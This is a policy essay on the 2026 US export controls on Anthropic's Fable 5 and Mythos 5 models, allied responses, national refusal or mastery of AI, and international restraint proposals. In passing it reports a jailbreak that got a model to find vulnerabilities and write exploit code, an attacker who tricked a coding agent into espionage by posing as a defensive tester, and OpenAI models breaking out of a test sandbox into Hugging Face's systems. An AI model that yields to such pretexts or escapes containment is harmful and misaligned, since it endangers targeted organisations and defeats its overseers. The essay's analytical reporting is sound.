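Three days after the release, on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Mondaq says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

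The document was an "is-informed" letter. Export controls usually work through published rules about which goods need a licence for which destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can instead use an is-informed letter to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. BIS doesn't have to consult anyone outside government first.

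The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under American export law, releasing technology to a foreign national there can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Anthropic's own foreign employees therefore lost access to the models, including some who had helped create them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that such a ban locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their flagship models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. That probably overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules don't count as foreign.

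American citizens could in theory have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all customers that evening. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and British users lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

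On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. The partners who regained access were American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable for a few more days because the letter did not cover it.

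Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier and made the promises to the government listed in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials would get earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and computing power for their own tests.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
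|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on the Commerce Department's list |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with partners abroad still waiting |

The last row matters for other countries because Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government before giving Mythos 5 to more partners, even though formal controls on the model had ended. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, written in July, reports that only approved American institutions had the model.

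### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations allow BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

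It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since its users never receive the weights. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Access might then amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Under the regulations, giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. If that possibility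 doesn't make sharing the program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

The disputes had a more orderly legal forerunner in the AI Diffusion Framework, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025) explains that exporters would need licences, with some exceptions, to send advanced chips anywhere outside 18 allied countries, and that most countries would have a quota of computing power. The framework also put export controls on model weights for the first time. Export law suits weights much better than conversations with a model, because weights are a file that somebody can copy and take abroad.

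The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, which it said had stifled American innovation. Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. A year later, Commerce therefore had no published rule on AI models that it was willing to use, so it improvised with a private letter in June that treated Britain and China alike. Under the framework, an ally could at least look up its own status.

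Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what would persuade him to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### What prompted it

Lutnick gave no reason in his first letter, and the explanations that circulated afterwards vary a lot in how well people have sourced them.

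The best-supported explanation is that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) reports that an administration official told Axios the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic later named the company as Amazon, whose researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

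Anthropic agrees that this report led to the directive but disputes that it was alarming. It says that in its own tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong incentive to play the problem down. But it named the models it tested, so others can check its claim more easily, and at least one security researcher who saw Amazon's work also considered that work ordinary defensive research.

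A second explanation is that officials suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos and feared that it would distil or reverse-engineer the model. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that this account comes from a single source and that Anthropic says the government never raised the matter. It would explain why Lutnick cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. It would also fit the letter of 26 June, in which the Commerce Department said it had evaluated "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). That wording is thin evidence, though, because "diversion" is a standard term in export control.

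The way the dispute ended suggests that the jailbreak prompted the controls. Commerce lifted them after Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. A better filter on Fable would do little about a foreign group that had already got into Mythos.

Other explanations are weaker still. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Some observers thought the motive was further punishment for the quarrel with the Pentagon. Several of these motives could have played a part.

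The uncertainty makes it harder for allies to know how to respond. If Washington was worried about Chinese access, a country could offer tighter security for the organisations that use the model. If the problem was a jailbreak, only Anthropic could fix it, and if it was a feud, neither measure would help.

### What allies and customers could do about it

The leaders of the G7 group of wealthy democracies met at Evian in France a few days later, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI joined them for lunch. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". Newsday (2026) reports that he pleaded with the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government could switch off access,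 and said France would invest more in its own industry in case cooperation failed.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that allies would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the next French presidential election, compared AI to nuclear power and described the choice as "Master it or suffer it".

The timing was awkward for the European Commission, which was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of AI chips and critical minerals (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026). Its spokesperson protested that the United States had no more trusted partner than Europe. The EU joined in late June anyway, while Europeans still had no access to either model. The National asked the State Department whether the restrictions contradicted the alliance, and a representative answered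 that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies could go together (*OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6*, 2026).

None of these governments had a formal remedy. Negotiating with Anthropic was pointless because the company wanted to restore access but couldn't. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy either. One customer with employees in Canada sued in a US court on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later. The G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models but disclosed few details.

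The available evidence doesn't show that allied pressure helped get the controls lifted, though it may have. In his letter lifting them, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks. American organisations also regained access to Mythos first.

The immediate damage was small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* points out that both models had only just become available, so probably no European company had yet built its business around them. The labour ministry that uses AI to summarise benefit claims could have gone back to Opus 4.8, perhaps after some testing. Greenberg Traurig warned its clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model might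 have an interruption. Cybersecurity agencies had more to lose, because older models were no substitute for Mythos 5. The same order would have done far more harm a year after release, when thousands of organisations depended on the models.

### The chokepoint effect

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains this kind of power in general terms. It observes that global networks, such as those for payments or internet traffic, tend to run through a few hubs. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and institutions that can use that authority, can monitor what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access to it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company through which banks send each other payment messages. In 2012, under American and European pressure,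 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, and Iran found it much harder to get paid for its oil.

Anthropic's models met the same conditions in June. For a few days they were the only publicly known source of some capabilities, the company was within reach of American law, and the is-informed letter let the government act within an afternoon. Weak legal grounds made little difference at first, because companies facing criminal penalties tend to obey and argue later. Froman compares American control over frontier models to China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz.

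This power is weaker than control over SWIFT because Anthropic couldn't cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans, whereas SWIFT could disconnect particular banks and leave the rest alone. The directive therefore hurt the country that issued it, and it lasted only 19 days. The second letter's list of approved organisations solves this problem for a model with few users. If AI companies learn to verify the nationality of all their customers, their host state could keep a ban on foreigners in place for much longer.

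SWIFT is also valuable because nearly every bank uses it, so a bank gains little by moving to a rival network alone. A customer who leaves Anthropic for another developer doesn't need other customers to follow for the new model to be useful. Anthropic's position as a hub therefore depends mostly on its models being better, and no developer has kept the lead for long. But most of the developers that have held the lead are American, so the US government's chokepoint is more durable than any one company's.

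As far as anyone has shown, the United States also wasn't trying to coerce its allies in June. Western governments wanted Iran to change its nuclear policy, but Washington asked nothing of France or Canada, which lost access as bystanders. A future administration that did want a trade or defence concession could more easily make the threat of a cutoff believable, because allies have already lost access.

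Together, the directive and the Pentagon dispute suggest that a host state can more easily stop a company from supplying a model than make it supply one on the state's terms. Foreign states could do neither; they could ask Anthropic for a place in Glasswing, but after 12 June they also needed Washington to agree.

### Whether the restriction was justified

The case for the restriction starts with an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that the company believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into spying on about thirty organisations by telling it that it was doing defensive security tests. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding vulnerabilities and sorting stolen data, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Mythos 5 was much better at this sort of work than the model the attackers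 had used.

A government can't take a capability back once it has spread. Hoefer argues that officials who wait for proof that a model gives attackers something new may act too late to matter. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, accept that if the safeguards on a model like Mythos failed, it could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure. Anthropic believes that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it complained that this decision did not follow a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

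Critics reply that the controls denied adversaries very little. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that at least four other countries have hacking capabilities equal or nearly equal to America's, and that China claims to have programs that find vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. The controls also took a defensive tool away from friendly countries. Critics also say the controls conflict with the administration's plan to get allies to build on American AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the embargo labelled allies as adversaries. Foreign customers could respond by moving to Chinese open-weight models.

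The claim that other models could do the same things is convincing for Fable 5 but much less so for Mythos 5. Anthropic's comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and the company also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. American and British testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model at such tasks, on 41 recent vulnerabilities in a widely used piece of browser software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about twenty of the vulnerabilities. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results, but the comparison is still fairly relevant to Mythos 5 because it had fewer safeguards to begin with.

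There was therefore a reasonable case for controlling who could use Mythos 5, as Anthropic was already doing. The case for withdrawing Fable 5 over Amazon's report was weak on the public evidence, though the government may have had intelligence it did not disclose. Neither argument justifies placing the same restriction on a British hospital as on a Chinese spy agency.

### Access since July

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce. Ya Libnan notes that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

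The government also got similar results without a letter. On 26 June, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, and it told the government who they were. It called this a short-term step. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the latest frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

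The rules for this arrangement were still not public in the autumn. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the administration's framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments. An ally would therefore struggle to know what it had to negotiate, let alone obtain a written guarantee of access like those some countries have for the EU's Galileo satellite system.

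In November Commerce published a rule on remote access to chips. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop people from getting around export controls by renting advanced American chips in third countries. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that it restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and adds licence requirements for five more countries. The rule doesn't settle whether a prompt from Paris to an American model counts as an export.

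## Whether refusing AI would protect a country

Bruno Retailleau's slogan after the June cut-off, "Master it or suffer it", assumes that a country can't simply refuse AI. Refusal could mean renouncing AI altogether, barring particular suppliers while using others, or joining other countries in limiting how far anybody develops the technology. A country can do either of the first two alone, but neither stops foreign developers from continuing their work. Joint limits would bind those developers too, if enough countries agreed to take part.

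### One country renounces AI

Suppose the government whose labour ministry uses AI to summarise benefit claims bans all use of AI in the country. No foreign company or government could then disrupt the ministry by withdrawing a model. But AI use abroad would still affect the country through cyberattacks, trade, tax revenue and war.

Cyberattacks are the best-documented channel. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which tested AI models on a simulated attack against a company's network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. The British and American testers who assessed the open-weight Kimi K3 in July also tried it on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. Kimi K3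 succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in six or seven.

Attackers can download open-weight models and train out the safeguards, or misuse closed models through ordinary customer accounts. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore worry that if another government cut a state's defenders off from frontier AI, its attackers would still have something nearly as good. A state that renounced AI would put itself in the same position.

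A country that refused AI could still defend itself to some extent. The AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and Woodward and Rogoyski think a poor country would almost certainly get more protection from fixing these than from training a model. The country would also benefit from other people's defensive AI. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, early enough for developers to fix it before attackers could exploit it. Anyone who installed the fix was safer, whether or not they used AI. But nobody abroad is likely to check the labour ministry's own payment software, so its staff would have to look for flaws there by hand.

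The second channel is trade. A manufacturer barred from using AI still has to compete with foreign manufacturers that use it. A ban also can't stop foreign customers from replacing the country's workers with AI, which matters a good deal for countries that sell bookkeeping or customer support abroad. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, expects AI to disrupt this kind of digital work most decisively. Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* concludes that low-income countries will have particularly little leverage, even those whose workers have been moving into more skilled digital jobs.

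When a country loses work to AI, its government also loses the tax on that work. If 50,000 people each earn $10,000 a year serving foreign clients and pay a fifth of it in tax, the government collects $100 million a year. When the clients switch to AI, some of the money that paid those wages goes to an AI company abroad. If the country has banned that company's products, it has no local sales of them to tax either.

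The military risk of refusing AI is the most speculative. Leicht leaves open whether AI will matter more for armed forces or for economic growth. If it mostly helps growth, an army without AI would fall behind gradually, along with its budget. If AI gives a decisive advantage in cyberattacks or in finding an enemy's nuclear weapons, the army could fall behind much faster. The risk is greater for a country with a hostile neighbour.

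Leicht thinks most countries without their own frontier models will by default get nearly all the risks of AI and few of its benefits, whether they buy AI or refuse it. Buyers would at least get cheaper goods and better software. But Leicht thinks even Europeans who were better off in absolute terms could become unable to resist American demands for land, resources or military bases, because the American economy would have grown so much more. Refusing AI wouldn't prevent this, since the growth would happen in the United States.

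It is uncertain how quickly any of this would hurt a country. Leicht points out that discovering a new material a few months early means little if it takes two years to get a product off the production line. If industry keeps moving at roughly that pace, a country could probably stay out of AI for a few years with tolerable harm. The harm would increase sharply if AI also automated the factories.

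### Italy blocks two chatbots

Barring a supplier is a much smaller step, and Italy has taken it twice. Both times its data protection authority, the Garante, acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

On 20 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, received a report of a data breach affecting ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing data in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). The order amounted to a ban, because a chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types.

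According to DataGuidance (2023), the Garante found breaches of five articles of the GDPR. Among other things, ChatGPT's information about people was not always accurate, and OpenAI did not check users' ages even though its terms set a minimum of 13. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it was doing about the problems.

OpenAI's executives spoke to the Garante on 5 April. Over the next two days the company offered to cooperate and asked the regulator to lift the block, as the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* records. The Garante then gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its conditions. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) says these covered transparency, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for training models on users' data.

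ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the Garante announced the ban. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* attributes the return to OpenAI's cooperation. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reports that the company had given Europeans more information about its use of data and made it easier for them to exercise their rights. OpenAI also gave some of this information to people outside Europe.

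Italy's regulator alone got OpenAI, a powerful American company, to change its behaviour within a month, and people in other countries benefited too. The GDPR probably helped, because it applies throughout the EU. Regulators in France or Germany could have acted on the same grounds, so OpenAI had much more than the Italian market to lose. But the concessions were about privacy. OpenAI kept its models, as well as its customers in other countries, and Italy was no better able to run its own AI system.

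The second block applied to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two companies behind the service for information. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, they answered that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed their app from Italian app stores, and that European law did not apply to them.

The Garante disagreed, because people in Italy could use the service. It found that the companies had failed to cooperate, explain their legal grounds for using people's data, or appoint a representative in the EU. The privacy policy was only in English, and DeepSeek stored the data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. The Garante ordered an immediate and "definitive" limit on processing the data of people in Italy. It opened an investigation at the same time, according to its *Artificial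 Intelligence* (2025).

This order had no end date and much less visible effect. On the day the Garante issued it, the app was gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the companies said they had removed it themselves. The website still worked for people who had already registered, as Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing* also notes. The order did not require DeepSeek to change its service in other countries.

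The order also applied only to DeepSeek's handling of personal data. DeepSeek's R1 is open-weight, so an Italian firm could run it without sending anything to China. Italy could therefore refuse the supplier and still use the model, which isn't possible with ChatGPT.

The two suppliers seem to have responded differently mainly because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, while DeepSeek claimed it had never been in the Italian market. Barring a supplier can protect people's data at home and help a country bargain with a company that wants its business. It does much less about the first kind of problem, where people abroad use AI against the country or outcompete it.

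### Restraint by many countries

Joint restraint is meant to solve that problem by limiting what anyone develops. Whether a country should take part depends on what it expects others to do. In the table below, two countries that could each build more powerful AI decide whether to hold back. The numbers are illustrative, higher numbers are better, and country A's result comes first.

| | B holds back | B develops |
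|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A develops** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A holds back alone, it gets 0, the worst result in the table. Both countries do better if they both hold back (3 each) than if they both develop (1 each). But each country gains a point by developing, whatever the other does, so without an enforceable agreement they both develop.

Now suppose developing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A expects 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from developing, so holding back is better when p is more than one half. Restraint can then last as long as each country has good reason to trust the other, which is why proposals for restraint put so much effort into inspections.

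Penalties could bring the 4 down to 2, and so could a belief that even the winner of a race would suffer. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race towards superintelligence also make racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race could start a war between great powers. It could also leave nobody in control of the AI, or undermine liberal democracy.

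Most countries have no frontier AI development to give up, so they are in neither A's position nor B's. They can still try to change the payoffs for countries that have it.

#### A treaty led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, believes superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably be catastrophic, and has drafted a full agreement to prevent it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They therefore want the United States and China to lead a coalition that eventually covers the whole world.

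The agreement would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train R1. Developers would need approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²² calculations. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce this, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban threshold, on rough assumptions about how efficiently people use them.

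Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because a coalition that limited only chips would have to monitor ever smaller computers. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without telling anyone.

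Countries that stayed outside or cheated would face export controls and sanctions. If these failed, members could take further steps to disrupt the project. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes possible enforcement more explicitly, including military force in extreme cases.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing wants this, but they think leaders would act if they understood the risk, and they propose starting with smaller steps. That is a fair answer if their estimate of the danger is right, but it would do little to persuade a government that thinks the danger is small.

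For a country worried about domination, a more important objection is that the United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, although others could join later. A middle power that signed would let the two countries it most depends on monitor its chips and restrict its research. Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then control the first superintelligence. A middle power could reasonably accept that argument and still refuse to sign without a seat on the council.

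#### A coalition of middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* starts instead with countries that can't compete in the race. It proposes that middle powers form a coalition and press the superpowers to join a system of inspections like MIRI's. It assumes that they would otherwise have to make a "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with a superpower and hoping that it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

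Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As a country outside the system pursued more dangerous research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation. Members would agree on the penalties in advance and impose them together, so the target couldn't direct all its retaliation at one of them. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

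The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of world output and 20 per cent of the world's population. The population condition is harder for rich countries to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada together produce more than a quarter of world output but have about 9 per cent of the world's people. They would need India, or several other populous countries, to join before the agreement could take effect.

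Critics of the plan doubt that the pressure would work. If American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was a few years away, they might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The United States could also offer members deals or threaten them, one by one, until some left. Amadori replied that the plan includes a right to self-defence for this reason, and that economic measures might at least slow the superpowers while the coalition prepared a military deterrent. He accepted that the first version did not deal with American pressure on individual members, and suggested heavy penalties for leaving.

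*The Closing Window* argues more generally that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to punish violations. That is plausible for the United States and China, which have the means. A coalition of middle powers might be just as worried but unable to coerce a nuclear-armed superpower. Even according to the plan, complete economic isolation might not be enough once a superpower believed it was close to winning.

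The coalition would therefore have to act early. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, written for Persuasion, Miotti (2026) points out that governments can monitor AI development now because it requires a large industrial process. Better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

National mastery can also work against joint restraint. *The Closing Window* warns that an agreement becomes harder to reach as AI development spreads to more countries, since each new developer would want something in return for what it gives up. A middle power that builds its own frontier model may get a stronger voice in negotiations, but it also makes a deal harder to reach.

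### The best case for refusal

The case for refusal is stronger when a country refuses some uses of AI and keeps the option of refusing more.

One reason refusing AI could protect a country is that people keep their skills. If the labour ministry still has enough caseworkers who can decide claims without AI, losing the model slows payments but doesn't stop them. If it has let them go, it has to recruit and train new ones while claimants wait. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations regularly practise switching to a backup model. A ministry could likewise practise working without any model.

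Countries can also use refusal to bargain with American developers, which earn an increasing share of their revenue abroad. Italy's experience with OpenAI suggests that this can work, at least in a large market and on a specific demand. It works much less well against the US government, which in June overrode Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping its foreign customers.

A country's threat to stop buying AI is also believable only if it can manage without it, so preserving the skills to work without AI strengthens its bargaining position. A country that has given up AI for good has no purchases to withhold, so a country is probably in the strongest position if it still buys AI but could stop.

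Voters in a democracy may also choose to refuse AI. They may prefer that a person decides whether somebody gets benefits, even if AI would be cheaper and about as accurate. They may also accept lower incomes to avoid changes they dislike. Estimates of lost growth can show what the choice costs, but not that it is wrong. Scher and colleagues mention a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

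A country can respect that choice without giving up every use of AI. A government could keep AI out of decisions about benefits but use it to find security flaws in the software that pays them. That would preserve much of what voters wanted to protect and avoid some of the worst risks of rejecting AI altogether.

### Adopting AI and mastering it

Even if refusing AI would leave a country exposed, it doesn't follow that the country should master AI, because mastery might also fail to protect it.

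A post on middle powers in Forethought's newsletter, for example, predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence under American jurisdiction, after which the United States might produce 99 per cent of world output. The best plan it offers middle powers is to make use of America's need for allies against China. If that forecast is right, a middle power could pay to build a frontier model of its own and still be far too weak to resist American demands. An argument for national mastery of AI has to show what a particular ability would protect the country from, and that the country could get that ability in time.

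Governments can also mistake using AI for mastering it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the Tony Blair Institute's view that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI. That is probably right about productivity, but using more of a foreign company's AI can give the company and its host state more power over the user.

The labour ministry might start by using AI for a tenth of its claims. If the supplier cut it off then, caseworkers could take over again within days. A few years later the ministry might use AI for every claim, with half as many staff following procedures designed around one company's product. It would be much more productive but also much easier to threaten, having adopted AI thoroughly without gaining any of the abilities that make up mastery.

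Leicht makes a similar point about countries. Whatever strategy a middle power chooses, it needs compute, model weights or access to other people's systems, and he says middle powers control none of these. That is a little too broad, because a government that has downloaded an open-weight model controls its copy. But most countries don't control their access to frontier AI.

Woodward and Rogoyski think dependent states most need to be able to evaluate, contain and operate whatever models they can get. The need for containment became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a security test broke out of what the company thought was an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame poor isolation and the decision to reduce the models' safeguards. An organisation can guard against similar accidents without owning a frontier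 model. It can give AI agents separate networks and credentials with limited access, and keep the ability to revoke their permissions.

Two ministries could therefore buy the same AI service and end up in very different positions. One might test the model on its own cases, limit what it can access, and keep a second model ready on its own servers, while the other might only sign the contract. The first ministry would pay more every year for precautions it might never need, and a finance minister looking for savings would have trouble seeing what the money was for.

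## What it would take for a country to master AI

A country's mastery of AI consists of several separate abilities, like those the more careful of the two ministries bought, and they differ enormously in price. Woodward and Rogoyski list four that they think states without frontier developers could afford. They omit frontier training because they consider it out of reach for states starting with little, so the figures for it in the first row below come from elsewhere in their paper.

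| Ability | Indicative cost | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Hundreds of millions of dollars per model in 2026, perhaps $1–3 billion by late 2027, plus the data centres | Foreign suppliers withhold their best models |
| Running models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions | A foreign company or government cuts off a model |
| Adapting models | Under $10 million per model | Developers neglect local languages and needs |
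| Testing models, and training people to operate them | Tens of millions a year | Officials can't judge or use the models on offer |
| Controlling data and law | Modest, mostly for legal and institutional work | Foreigners see sensitive data |

Woodward and Rogoyski say the last four figures are order-of-magnitude estimates from their own synthesis. They give no sources for individual rows, but some rows can be roughly checked against other evidence.

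### Checking the cheaper abilities

The Chinese company Moonshot recommends running its model Kimi K3, one of the best open-weight models, on at least 64 closely linked AI chips. Nvidia sells racks of 72, enough for one copy. The research firm Bernstein estimated that a rack costs about $5.9 million, including buildings and power equipment, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). A government could therefore buy about 17 racks for $100 million and run a copy of the model on each. That fits Woodward and Rogoyski's range, although whether 17 copies would be enough depends on how many officials need them at once.

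The figure for adapting models looks plausible too. CNAS records that a group led by SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, trained a large Korean-language model from scratch on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips in about 73 days, or between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours. Assuming a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the run cost between $4.5 million and $6.7 million. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less computing, though salaries, data and failed experiments add to the cost of both. A fine-tuned model gets most of its abilities from the original, so a country that relies on fine-tuning needs somebody else to keep publishing good weights.

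Woodward and Rogoyski's figure for testing is harder to check because they don't give the budget of any organisation that does it. One reason a country would want to be able to test models is that a supplier can change them without saying so. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes a policy under which Anthropic could quietly make a model's answers worse when a customer seemed to be using them to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. A ministry that ran the same test cases every week would have some chance of noticing a change like that.

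Laws cost little to pass, but how much they achieve depends on the supplier, as Italy found with OpenAI and DeepSeek. They can also protect less than they appear to. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025), by two researchers at the consultancy Accenture, distinguishes data localisation from data sovereignty. Localisation means that data stays on servers inside the country, but a foreign company may still manage those servers and read what is on them. Sovereignty, as the paper defines it, requires control over the whole system that stores and processes the data.

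They also warn that a country can lose control of a system gradually after launch. Updates, retraining on users' feedback and connections to outside services can each make a domestic system dependent on foreigners again. A country therefore has to pay for these abilities every year, even where the table gives a price per model.

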